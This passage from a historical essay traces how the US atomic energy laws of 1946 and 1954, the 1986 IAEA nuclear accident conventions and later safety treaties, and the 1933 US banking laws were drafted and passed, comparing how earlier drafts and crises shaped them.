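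Accounts differ on who wrote the McMahon bill. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history published by the Oak Ridge weapons plant, calls McMahon the principal author, and the Nuclear Museum also credits him, while the National WWII Museum attributes the bill to his committee. There is also some evidence that the government lawyer Byron Miller helped write it. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a blog post that draws on Miller's 1948 article about the law, names him as one of the people most responsible for writing it. The archive entry for AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers* lists drafts of the legislation and links the collection to the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion.

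Most likely McMahon set the bill's aims and fought for it, while Miller and others did much of the drafting. Senators seldom write long technical bills themselves, and "author" often means sponsor. Still, owning drafts does not prove that Miller wrote them, and it is unclear which clauses were his. If he was working for Snyder's office at the time, the office that told Truman what was wrong with the first bill also helped write the second.

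Truman endorsed the main principles of McMahon's bill in a letter dated 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He asked for a commission composed "exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve, and for members who worked for the government full time. He preferred three commissioners to five. He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and he asked for genuine freedom to conduct independent research.

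Groves opposed the McMahon bill. According to *The McMahon Bill*, from the same history of the Manhattan Project, he thought its security provisions were weak and its military representation too small, and he did not want civilians to have custody of the weapons. He also defended part-time commissioners, arguing that more eminent people would accept the job if it were part-time.

### How the winning bill moved towards the losing one

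On 16 February 1946 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet official in Canada, had defected and that the Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, at which Groves revealed that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. This second shock came while the Senate committee was still working on the bill.

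McMahon's original text had promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and devoted a section to it. According to Y-12's history, Congress removed that section and rewrote the statement of purpose before the law passed. The heading "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, "restricted data" covers all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power, unless the commission releases it. The rule on disclosure applies to anyone who holds such data, lawfully or not. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could bring life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. Disclosing it with just reason to believe that it would injure the country or help a foreign one could bring ten years in prison, the same term that had alarmed scientists in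 October.

The final secrecy clauses were in some ways milder than those of the earlier bill. Every penalty for disclosure in the Act required intent or reason to expect harm, whereas the National WWII Museum describes the earlier bill as punishing laboratory staff for sharing any atomic information. The Act also instructed the commission to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas and to distribute enough material for widespread independent research. Still, it made secrecy the default for a whole subject, although McMahon's supporters had begun with a bill about openness.

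The military regained some influence through an amendment by Vandenberg, the senator who had held up the War Department's bill. The amendment created a Military Liaison Committee, with members chosen by the secretaries of war and the navy. The commission had to consult the committee on anything the committee considered relevant to military applications. If the two disagreed, the committee could appeal to either secretary, who could take the matter to the president for a final decision.

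| | War Department bill, 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members; four officers in the July draft | Five full-time members | Five full-time members |
| Serving officers | Eligible as administrator and deputy | No exception for them | One reserved post, director of military application |
| Secrecy | Up to ten years in prison for breaches | Free dissemination of basic science | "Restricted data" secret unless released; penalties up to death |
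| Military advice | Board on military applications in the July draft | No liaison committee | Liaison committee with a route of appeal to the president |

The commissioners in the final Act were civilians in practice, although the text does not call them that. The Act barred them from any other employment and lifted the older restrictions on military officers in civil posts only for the director of military application. This was close to Harrison's July 1945 suggestion of a civilian commission with a military body beside it. In 1958, Eisenhower offered the armed forces a similar place in the Federal Aviation Agency.

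The Senate committee finished its bill in April, after more than five months of work and a last dispute, reported by TIME, over whether members should be civilian or military. The bill also provided for a permanent Joint Committee of Congress to oversee the commission (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946). The Senate passed it by voice vote on 1 June after little more than two hours of debate, according to TIME. The House approved it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, with amendments that the conference committee mostly removed. Truman signed it 224 days after McMahon introduced it and 360 days after Hiroshima.

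### What defeated the draft, and what survived

Closed drafting was partly unavoidable, because until 6 August nobody could have asked the laboratories' staff to comment on a public law without breaking wartime secrecy. But the War Department then had 58 days before the bill reached Congress. It could have consulted the scientists in that time, though they would have told it little that Bush and Conant had not already said. By October the draft had gone through several revisions without comment from its strongest opponents.

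Leaving out the scientists probably hurt the bill more than its wording did. They knew the subject far better than the legislators, who had no precedents or settled party positions to follow, and the new commission would need scientists to work for it. The final Act provides some evidence for this view. It contained severe secrecy provisions and still passed easily, so such provisions alone cannot explain why the first bill failed. The comparison is imperfect because the spy case had made secrecy more popular by then. But McMahon's committee had also spent months listening to scientists, who had already won full-time civilian commissioners.

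The rushed hearings turned a dispute among specialists into a question of fair procedure and made the bill's sponsors look as if they had something to hide. If May had held two weeks of hearings at the start, the bill might have survived with civilian administrators and lighter penalties. It would then have reached the Senate in a form Truman could defend. Vandenberg's delay also mattered, because the scientists needed time to organise and had no bill of their own in October.

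Truman could drop a finished draft without a replacement because the Army was still running the atomic programme and could continue until a new body took over. A government facing a banking collapse could not have waited like this. Royall had defended the military seats by predicting that they would speed the bill through Congress, but suspicion of military control did more than anything else to stop it.

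Several of the War Department's ideas appear in the Act, including a powerful single commission, specialist advisers and tight control of information. So does the power to pay local governments in place of taxes, which the Interim Committee had discussed in July. The draft doesn't deserve credit for all of these. Truman and many of the scientists wanted a government monopoly anyway, and the spy case explains the secrecy clauses better than any text from 1945. Congress would probably have created an atomic energy commission without the War Department's draft. The draft's clearest effect was to give its opponents a specific proposal to organise against.

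The Act's secrecy rules also stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb and had wartime agreements on cooperation after the war. The Senate had not seen the main agreement with Britain, and McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that if senators had known of it, there would have been no McMahon Act. Civilian custody of the weapons weakened too. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the commission kept almost the entire stockpile under Truman, but that the military took custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward.

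### The rewrite of 1954

The 1946 Act left little room for private nuclear power. The government owned all fissionable material, and no company could own a plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Before licensing any civilian use, the commission had to report to Congress and wait 90 days. The Act's drafters expected to revise these rules, and they acknowledged in the opening section that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy.

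Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology, created pressure for a change without a new disaster. The commission gave the Joint Committee draft amendments in 1953. The committee, led by Representative Sterling Cole and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, then drafted its own bill. TIME's *What It Proposes* described the bill's two aims as creating a private atomic power industry and preparing allied nations for atomic warfare and peacetime uses of atomic energy. Companies could now own reactors and sell electricity under licence, while the government still owned the nuclear materials.

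Cole introduced the bill in the House on 30 June 1954, and Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on 30 August, 61 days later. The bill passed quickly despite opposition, by 231 votes to 154 in the House and 57 to 28 in the Senate. Congress had a specialist committee that had overseen the field for years and could write the bill itself. Even so, the new law persuaded few companies to build reactors. Accidents at research reactors had made them fear the cost of a larger accident, and in 1957 Congress limited their liability.

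## Nuclear accidents: the two treaties adopted five months after Chernobyl

When Congress passed the atomic energy acts of 1946 and 1954, the United States had no commercial nuclear power station, so neither law responded to a reactor accident. International law on such accidents came much later. On 26 September 1986, 153 days after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, member states of the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. One requires governments to warn other countries of an accident, and the other sets the terms for helping a country that has had one. Treaties usually take years, so advocates of similar agreements on AI sometimes cite these two. Much of the treaties' content, however, came from voluntary guidelines that experts had written after an earlier accident.

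### What Three Mile Island left behind

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, and its report prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reform operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which writes operating standards, inspects plants and compares their performance. INPO relies on pressure from other operators more than on law. After Chernobyl, operators around the world formed an association on the same model.

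The accident harmed no other country, and foreign governments mostly treated it as a source of lessons for their own regulators. But it showed how much outside help a country might need. The technical staff at the site grew from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, and specialists from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan joined the recovery work, according to *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire said they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone.

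Foreign help raised legal questions. An engineer whose advice made things worse might be sued, local authorities might tax his equipment, and the two governments might disagree about who was in command and who would pay. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) mentions a mid-1960s draft of a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance, which governments gave up as unattainable. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the IAEA then circulated model agreements in 1967 for countries to use among themselves. In 1981 the United States began pressing for a convention to settle these questions in advance.

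Some European governments doubted that a convention was necessary. As a compromise, the IAEA's executive body, the Board of Governors, asked a group of experts in February 1982 to study how best to arrange mutual help. The experts accepted the substance of the American position but recommended a published circular instead of a treaty, which could take too long.

The IAEA then published two sets of non-binding guidelines. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) was already organised like a treaty, with provisions on command, costs, liability, immunities, customs and disputes. The eight-page *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advised neighbouring states on which accidents to report to each other and how to plan for them together. In May 1985, less than a year before Chernobyl,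 the State Department told GAO that many governments thought a convention would intrude on domestic matters such as the regulation of nuclear safety, and that the department saw "no prospect of an imminent change".

### From the explosion to the signatures

The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation on 28 April. An IAEA document of 20 May carried a call by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. The next day the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements.

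The IAEA's secretariat prepared a working draft of each agreement, and the IAEA later published these drafts with the two sets of guidelines. The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains their final texts and a record of their last session, lists participants from 62 states and 10 international organisations. The experts agreed on both texts by consensus, though several recorded objections.

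The Board commended the texts on 22 September, and a special session of the IAEA's General Conference opened two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the 94 delegations present adopted both treaties without a formal vote on 26 September, and that 50 countries signed at once.

The experts had also made it easy for the treaties to take effect. Each needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signing, unless it chose to ratify later. Three states consented by signing on the first day, and the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) came into force on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion. The assistance convention followed on 26 February 1987. Argentina's expert disliked the arrangement because a government that signed without comment would be bound.

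### What a government must report, and when

Under the 1985 guideline, a government should report an event involving an actual or potential release of radioactive material that had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The experts kept this phrase in August 1986. Article 1 of their text applies when a release occurs or "is likely to occur", has crossed or may cross a border, and could be of such significance for another state. *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* (Flakus and Johnson, 1998) summarizes the convention in words close to the August text, so the General Conference seems not to have changed this part.

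The convention set a slightly higher threshold than the guideline, since a release had to be likely and not just possible, but it protected many more countries. The guideline was for neighbours, and its practical test was whether a plant's emergency planning zone, the area in which authorities prepare protective measures, crossed a border. It would not have helped Sweden in April 1986. The convention requires a government to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and every state that the accident affects or may affect, however far away.

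Article 5 lists what the government must then report, including the facility, the time and nature of the accident, its likely development, the characteristics of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring and the protective measures. Nearly all of this is in the guideline too. The main addition is the cause of the accident, if the government knows or suspects it. The similar lists are weak evidence that the drafters worked from the guideline, because any group of specialists might have written them, and some European countries had signed bilateral agreements on notification since 1977. The repeated phrase about radiological safety significance is better evidence. The link is explicit in the assistance convention, whose preamble mentions the IAEA's guidelines on mutual assistance.

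The rule on confidentiality changed more. The guideline advised governments to keep all the information they received confidential. According to Argentina's expert, the first proposal in the negotiations was a good-faith clause under which governments would use the information only to protect public health, not for political or commercial ends. The final text lets them use it freely unless the country that had the accident supplies it in confidence. This is more open than the guideline, but that country can still restrict whatever it chooses.

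Much of the argument in August was about the threshold for notification. The experts from Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted a government to notify others as soon as it took emergency measures to protect its own people. The Swiss expert pointed out that a warning triggered by radiation abroad was not an early one, and that other countries needed time to prepare in case the wind changed. Opponents replied that the Board had asked only for a convention on accidents with possible effects across borders. Italy refused to join the consensus on this point.

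Chernobyl suggests that Italy was right. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet investigation, said officials had been slow to disclose the accident because they had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would leave the country. If so, they could have made the same mistake under Article 1 without breaking it. But they had evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April, a day before the Swedish discovery, and under the proposal by Austria, Italy and Switzerland, that evacuation would have required them to notify other countries. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what difference the convention would have made in April, he said only that an obligation was different from a guideline.

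The phrase taken from the guideline was part of the problem because neither text defined it. The Swiss expert noted that European countries had interpreted the international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and he wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to agree on a uniform meaning. A vague phrase could be tolerable in advice to neighbours who would work out the details together, but in a worldwide treaty it let the government with the most to hide judge first whether the phrase applied.

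The negotiators also dropped some useful parts of the guideline, which had recommended joint cross-border emergency planning, with shared exercises and comparable measurements. Iran's expert proposed mentioning advance planning in the convention but withdrew the proposal when the American expert objected. Argentina's expert complained that the text did not reflect everything in the 1985 document. He also regretted the loss of an article that would have required affected countries to send the IAEA their contamination measurements so that others could track the radioactive cloud.

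### Accidents with nuclear weapons

Disagreement over whether to cover accidents with nuclear weapons nearly prevented agreement in 1986. The 1985 guideline had not addressed the question, since it dealt only with nuclear facilities. India, Argentina, France, Greece, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted the convention to cover every nuclear accident with significant effects abroad. The United States wanted it to cover reactors and the facilities that make, process and store nuclear fuel, whether civil or military. The US expert said that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to public health to justify the convention's detailed duties, and also cited national security. Until the day before the final session, he was under instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons.

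India's expert answered both arguments. He said that if states' safety precautions for their weapons were as good as they claimed, they would have almost nothing to report, and that a prompt warning after an accident would not reveal any secrets. Iran's expert had threatened to block the consensus.

The chairman, the Dutch ambassador L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, found a compromise in an additional article, Article 3, under which governments "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. This added nothing legally, since any government could already issue a warning, but it was politically useful because it let governments acknowledge that other accidents mattered and gave the nuclear powers a provision to attach promises to. China and Britain told the final session that they would report accidents with their weapons. The United States said that as a matter of policy it would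 report all accidents with effects abroad, and the Soviet expert said the new article created the conditions for his country to do the same. Indonesia's expert said these assurances had enabled him to support the article. Van Gorkom asked the nuclear powers to confirm their policies in September, and all five, including France, gave the pledge.

The convention covers reactors on warships, because Article 1 includes any reactor "wherever located". The Swiss expert said this was the first time a multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities. The convention leaves weapons and weapons tests to each government's discretion. In a chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, the lawyer Berthold Moser calls this omission regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their armed forces.

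### Why the Soviet Union agreed

The Soviet government had kept silent about Chernobyl for nearly three days, yet five months later it signed a treaty that required prompt warnings. It probably agreed partly because the treaty required so little. The government of the country where an accident happens first judges whether the effects abroad will be significant, and it can mark its information as confidential. The treaty does not provide for inspections, set standards for reactors or deal with compensation, although western European governments said the accident had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food. Two conventions on nuclear liability already existed, but the Soviet Union had joined neither. It refused to consider paying and argued that there was no international mechanism to determine liability.

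Soviet officials were also familiar with the forum and the text. Soviet experts had attended the 1982 and 1984 meetings that led to the guidelines, so they could hardly dismiss the ideas as a Western response to Chernobyl. In 1983 the Soviet Union had agreed to take part in the IAEA's system for reporting incidents at power plants. That September it also described a serious fire at a plant in Soviet Armenia to a meeting of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of industrialised countries. The United States still held back from joining the system because American officials doubted that the Soviet Union would share much of value.

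Finally, East and West both wanted the treaties to help restore public confidence in nuclear energy. Most delegations at the special session said the agreements would do so, and that nuclear energy remained essential to modern economies. According to the IAEA's record of the session, one delegate said the future of the industry was at stake. In late August Soviet specialists had given other countries a detailed account of the accident, which suggests that Gorbachev's government had decided by then that openness would harm it less than further secrecy. Its motives can only be inferred, but a treaty that let Moscow show good faith without accepting supervision or paying compensation was attractive.

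The guidelines perhaps did not matter very much for the notification convention. After Chernobyl, nearly everyone could see that governments should warn each other, and lawyers could have taken a workable text from the bilateral agreements in Europe. The assistance convention depended more on earlier work. Governments had hesitated since 1981 over clauses on costs, lawsuits and immunities, and experts had already negotiated a version of them. The 1984 guideline advised that the country asking for help "should" have overall control of the operation on its territory, and Article 3 of the assistance convention makes this the country's responsibility unless the parties agree otherwise. Neither text requires any country to provide help.

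The convention also kept the guidelines' protection for countries that give help, an American concern from the start. Argentina's expert protested that a country receiving help would have to bear the damage from its own emergency and also be responsible for any losses the helpers suffered. He compared the result to a commercial service contract. Without the guidelines, negotiating this protection might easily have taken another year or two, and by then there would have been less pressure to reach an agreement.

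### Reactor safety took eight years

The 1986 treaties deal with what governments do once an accident has begun or seems likely. They do nothing to make a reactor less likely to explode, although Moser attributes the disaster largely to the design of the Chernobyl reactor, which had no protective shell of steel and concrete. Blix said in September 1986 that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards, but governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, and it did not include such standards.

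The IAEA had been publishing detailed safety codes and guides for years, and negotiators could have made some of them binding, so the lack of a text does not fully explain the delay. Reactors, unlike ships and aircraft, stay in one country, and governments had long treated their safety as a domestic matter. The State Department had described the same objection in 1985. After Chernobyl, it no longer prevented treaties on warning and assistance, which left each government in charge of its own plants. Binding design rules would have let foreigners decide whether a country's existing reactors were good enough, and some of those reactors could have met such rules only at great expense, or not at all.

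The 1994 convention therefore commits its parties to general safety principles. It covers only civil power plants on land. Its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant. Governments report on their own plants and review one another's reports, so the main sanction is criticism from other regulators, much as INPO relies on criticism from other operators. An NRC document written to prepare the American delegation for the final conference records concern that the negotiators' finished draft did not properly define the rules for peer review.

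In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but produced no new treaty. In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary action plan on nuclear safety. Most of the serious contamination was in Japan, and the conventions on warning and assistance already existed. The remaining gap was in binding rules for the reactors themselves, which governments had previously been unable to agree on.

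Switzerland tried to fill this gap by proposing an amendment to the 1994 convention. New plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Governments would also have to use this objective when deciding how to improve existing plants. The proposal was short and clearly worded, and the parties held a conference on it in Vienna in February 2015. The United States was among the opponents, arguing in part that ratification would take years. The cost of altering old reactors was probably at least as important. The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which sets out similar aims as guiding principles for governments. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable".

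## Banking: the emergency law and the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933

By early March 1933, every American state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, so Congress had far less time to act than the governments that spent eight years agreeing on the Convention on Nuclear Safety while most reactors kept producing electricity. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, the first day of a special session, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it that evening, five days after his inauguration. On 16 June he signed the Banking Act of 1933, or Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking and created federal deposit insurance. Both laws used proposals that predated the panic. Officials of the outgoing and incoming administrations wrote the emergency law together, and the June law came from a bargain between its two sponsors in Congress.

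### The panic of February and March

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay them all at once. If customers fear the bank will fail, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, and even a sound bank can run out of cash. According to ProQuest, 5,504 American banks shut between 1930 and February 1933. The final panic began in Detroit, where the Union Guardian Trust Company needed a government loan. Awalt (1969), in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*, recalls that Henry Ford refused to let the loan rank ahead of the $7.5 million his company had on deposit there. Michigan's governor closed the state's banks on 14 February, and depositors elsewhere rushed to withdraw cash. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, calculates that currency held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, more than 30 percent, between 8 February and 8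 March. Depositors and foreign banks also wanted gold. By 3 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held gold worth 24 percent of its notes, although the law required 40 percent.

### What officials had already drafted

Two of the five titles of the Emergency Banking Act came from drafts that Francis Awalt and Walter Wyatt had written together. Awalt was the acting comptroller of the currency, who supervised nationally chartered banks, and Wyatt was the general counsel of the Federal Reserve Board. Awalt kept the drafts locked in his office.

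The draft that became Title II dealt with national banks that had already closed. To reorganise one, Awalt's office needed the agreement of every creditor and shareholder, so a small minority could block a rescue that most wanted. Awalt thought a law based on bankruptcy principles could bind the minority, and Wyatt agreed. Awalt saw no chance of getting the draft enacted, so he locked it up, but it was later included in full in the Act of March 1933.

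Title III allowed banks to raise money by selling preferred stock. Ordinary bank shares carried double liability, meaning shareholders could lose more than they had invested, so hardly anyone would buy them in a depression. In March 1932 Franklin Fort, a New Jersey banker and former Republican congressman, suggested preferred stock to President Herbert Hoover. The comptroller at the time feared that another law to help banks would alarm the public. Fort tried again in January 1933, and Treasury Secretary Ogden Mills supported drafting a bill. Senator Carter Glass, a Virginia Democrat and former Treasury secretary, asked Awalt for a copy but did not introduce it.

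Preparation for closing the banks went back to 1918, when a lawyer for the Federal Reserve Board put wording into the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law, that a later government could use to stop gold exports. Wyatt looked into this power in 1932. Eugene Meyer, the board's chairman, told him to put nothing in writing, because Hoover was so nervous that he might use the power if a memorandum showed he had it. By mid-February 1933 officials at the board and the Treasury were urging Hoover to use it, and the Cato Institute notes that Wyatt drafted a resolution for the purpose.

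| Title | What it did | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|
| I | Approved the closure of the banks and let the president regulate banking and gold in an emergency | Built on the wartime law; drafted in March 1933 |
| II | Let the comptroller appoint conservators for weak national banks and reorganise them | Finished draft by Awalt and Wyatt |
| III | Let banks issue preferred stock and a federal agency buy it | Draft of early 1933; federal purchases added in March |
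| IV | Let the Federal Reserve Banks issue emergency currency against banks' assets | Plan of 6–7 March, on the model of a 1908 law |
| V | Provided $2 million to carry out the Act | Probably drafted in March 1933 |

Greene writes in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* that Treasury staff prepared the legislation during Hoover's administration. That is accurate for Title II and most of Title III, but Hoover's officials did much of the work on the rest after he had left office.

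### The handover

Hoover and Roosevelt did not cooperate. On 2 March Hoover asked the Federal Reserve Board whether he should declare a national bank holiday, meaning a compulsory closure. Because his attorney general considered the legal authority "a mere shoe string", Hoover would act only if Roosevelt promised to call Congress into session to pass emergency legislation. Roosevelt replied that Hoover already had enough authority and refused to commit himself before taking office at noon on 4 March.

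With no agreement, Meyer and his staff spent the last night of Hoover's term asking state governors to close the banks. Governor Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania, who was in Washington, did not answer his telephone or his door, so they sent a fire engine to wake him. As president-elect, Roosevelt had an ordinary reason to avoid responsibility for decisions he could not control. That reason is enough to explain his refusal, although the biographer Jonathan Alter, whom Silber cites, found it hard to avoid concluding that Roosevelt let the economy sink so that he could make a more dramatic entrance.

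Their officials worked together much better. William Woodin, Roosevelt's Treasury secretary, asked Mills to stay and help. On 4 March Mills sent him an outline for reopening the banks in stages. The soundest would open first, with enough currency to meet every demand, and weaker ones would follow once they had new capital. The next day Woodin and Roosevelt's other advisers met bankers, Federal Reserve officials and members of Congress, who agreed only on a bank holiday. The proclamation Roosevelt signed, dated 6 March (U.S. Government Printing Office, 1933), was a lightly edited version of one officials had prepared under Hoover.

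On 6 March Mills gave up on the large conference and gathered a few people in his office. He proposed that banks use scrip, a temporary substitute for money. Emanuel Goldenweiser, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, suggested that the Federal Reserve Banks instead issue real currency backed by whatever assets a bank could offer. The group had a definite plan by 2:30 the next morning, and the Roosevelt adviser Adolf Berle was there for the last few hours. Lawyers from Congress, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve then wrote the bill. The bill's section on currency had a precedent in the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908, whose emergency notes had helped to stop a panic in 1914.

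Awalt's account is probably reliable on the main point, although he wrote it 25 years later and had an interest in showing that his drafts mattered. Raymond Moley, a close adviser to Roosevelt who worked beside Awalt that week, brought the memoir to the attention of the journal that published it. Moley had little reason to promote a false story that gave Hoover's men so much of the credit. The partnership was fragile. Awalt recalls that hostility to Mills soon forced Mills out, and that the new administration did not want a partner of the bank J. P. Morgan, who had helped with the plan, to be involved.

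### One day in Congress

The House met at noon on 9 March and first had to elect a Speaker, swear in its members and hear a dispute over a seat from Maine. Roosevelt urged members in a message sent with the banking bill to approve it quickly, according to Financial History (2023). HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023) reports that the House debated the bill for one hour and passed it at four o'clock. The House had certainly passed it by late afternoon, when it notified the Senate.

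The Congressional Record (1933) shows Senator Duncan Fletcher of Florida asking the banking committee to report the bill the same day, within an hour if it could. Peter Norbeck of South Dakota did not object, but he warned that anyone who framed important banking legislation in an hour was liable to get into trouble. Huey Long of Louisiana said he had been trying all night and all day to find out what the bill contained. HeinOnline claims that no member of Congress read the bill. That is probably an exaggeration, because a small number of confidential copies had gone to the committee. Most senators, however, had no copy when the bill was introduced.

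Awalt, the Senate committee's only witness, testified that about 5,300 national banks could reopen with the new law and only 2,600 without it. The bill gave officials wide powers. Arthur Vandenberg, the Michigan Republican who later held up the War Department's atomic energy bill, asked Fletcher, the banking bill's Senate sponsor, whether the comptroller would deliberately close every bank that was not fully solvent that day. Fletcher thought such a rule would be unfair, but he could not say what the comptroller would do.

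The Senate passed the bill 73 to 7, according to the Congressional Record. Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 p.m., 23 days after Michigan closed its banks and three days after the national holiday began. Fletcher had argued for speed because the holiday would expire at midnight. A promise to reopen the banks meant little until Congress acted, so members had a strong reason to pass the text in front of them.

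Norbeck's warning was partly justified. Long had complained that the bill would save large banks and close small ones under state charters, most of which did not belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Senate did not adopt his amendment, which would have let the president declare any state bank a member. On 24 March, 15 days after the Act, Congress passed a supplementary law that allowed the Federal Reserve Banks to lend directly to state banks outside the System. Henry Steagall of Alabama, who chaired the House banking committee, was behind the change. A sunset clause ended the arrangement after a year at most.

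### What happened when the banks reopened

Officials had to decide which banks were sound. Awalt had sent for several lawyers to help, including Kenneth Royall, who later drafted the War Department's atomic energy bill. Another lawyer spent a night marking the strongest banks on a map for Roosevelt with coloured pins. Awalt warned the president that some unsound banks might be allowed to open in the rush. Roosevelt replied curtly that only sound banks would open, and he told the country so by radio on 12 March.

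Awalt and Woodin wanted each regional Federal Reserve Bank to approve the openings in its district, because a Reserve Bank that had called a bank sound would have to lend to it in a run. The Reserve Banks feared losses, and on 11 March Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to reimburse them. Even so, the head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank refused until two in the morning to approve the Bank of America, which owed its depositors more than $600 million.

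Banks began reopening on 13 March, and customers queued to put their money back. By the end of the month they had returned $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of what they had withdrawn since early February. When the stock exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was 15.34 percent higher than on 3 March. Silber compares this rise with the standard deviation of daily returns, which was 2.48 percent, or about 7 percent over eight trading days. The rise was therefore roughly twice what ordinary fluctuation would produce.

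Silber concludes that the Act and the Federal Reserve's promise of unlimited currency amounted to a full guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks. Newspapers described it that way at the time. The *New York Times* reported that some bankers thought the government was guaranteeing deposits "not officially but morally". Silber acknowledges that most depositors didn't read the *New York Times*, and the effects of the law and Roosevelt's broadcast can't be separated.

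The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore give the holiday little credit. They argue that share prices rose later in 1933 because Roosevelt let the dollar fall. Silber objects that they overlooked the jump on 15 March. But the Act also gave the president power over gold, so investors may have bought shares that day because they expected a weaker dollar. The return of the cash is better evidence for Silber. New rules let banks refuse withdrawals intended for hoarding, but they do not explain why people chose to deposit more.

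If Silber is right, the currency title did the most to restore confidence, and Mills's group had worked it out only three days before the vote. Awalt's drafts contributed the power to buy preferred stock, which allowed officials to license banks that needed capital and supply the capital later, much as the Treasury did for banks in 2008. Without the drafts, Congress would almost certainly still have passed some emergency law that week, since it was willing to give Roosevelt nearly anything he asked for. But fewer banks would probably have opened in March, and the comptroller would still have needed unanimous consent to reorganise the others.

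### Glass's bill and Steagall's condition

Glass had introduced his own banking bill in January 1932, more than a year before the panic, to keep banks from diverting depositors' money into speculation. Bankers, economists and the Federal Reserve Board criticised it at length. According to Federal Reserve History's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, the Senate passed the bill, but the House adjourned before reaching a decision.

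Proposals for deposit insurance had a much longer record of failure, as members of Congress had been making them for decades. Under such a scheme, banks pay into a fund that repays depositors if a bank fails. Large banks opposed it because they expected to pay for the mistakes of small ones. Glass and Roosevelt opposed it too. The FDIC, the agency that now runs the scheme, notes in its history that people generally blamed the bank failures of the early 1930s on bad management. Anyone who believed this could easily see insurance as a reward for bad management.

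The failures were concentrated among small banks. Of the 2,290 banks that failed in 1931, 1,772 were outside the Federal Reserve System. Steagall had already secured help for such banks in the March amendment, and he supported Glass's bill only after Glass's side accepted deposit insurance. Citizendium's *Banking Act of 1933* credits the insurance amendment to Vandenberg, whose state had been the first to close its banks in the panic.

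The final Act prohibited commercial banks from underwriting corporate securities, which means buying new shares and bonds from companies to resell to investors. It also regulated the interest banks paid on deposits and restricted loans for buying securities, according to Klebaner's *Banking Act of 1933 Reorganizes the American Banking System* (2023). The Act created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which began insuring deposits on 1 January 1934, initially up to $2,500 per account.

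The panic does not fully explain why deposit insurance passed this time, because it had eased before Roosevelt signed the Act. Two days before the signing, the public held $5.44 billion in currency, slightly less than on 8 February. The implicit guarantee in the emergency law had also weakened demand for an explicit one, according to the *New York Times* in March. But 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed in mid-April. Insurance would not repay their customers, because it covered only future losses, but those customers could tell their representatives what it was like to lose access to their savings.

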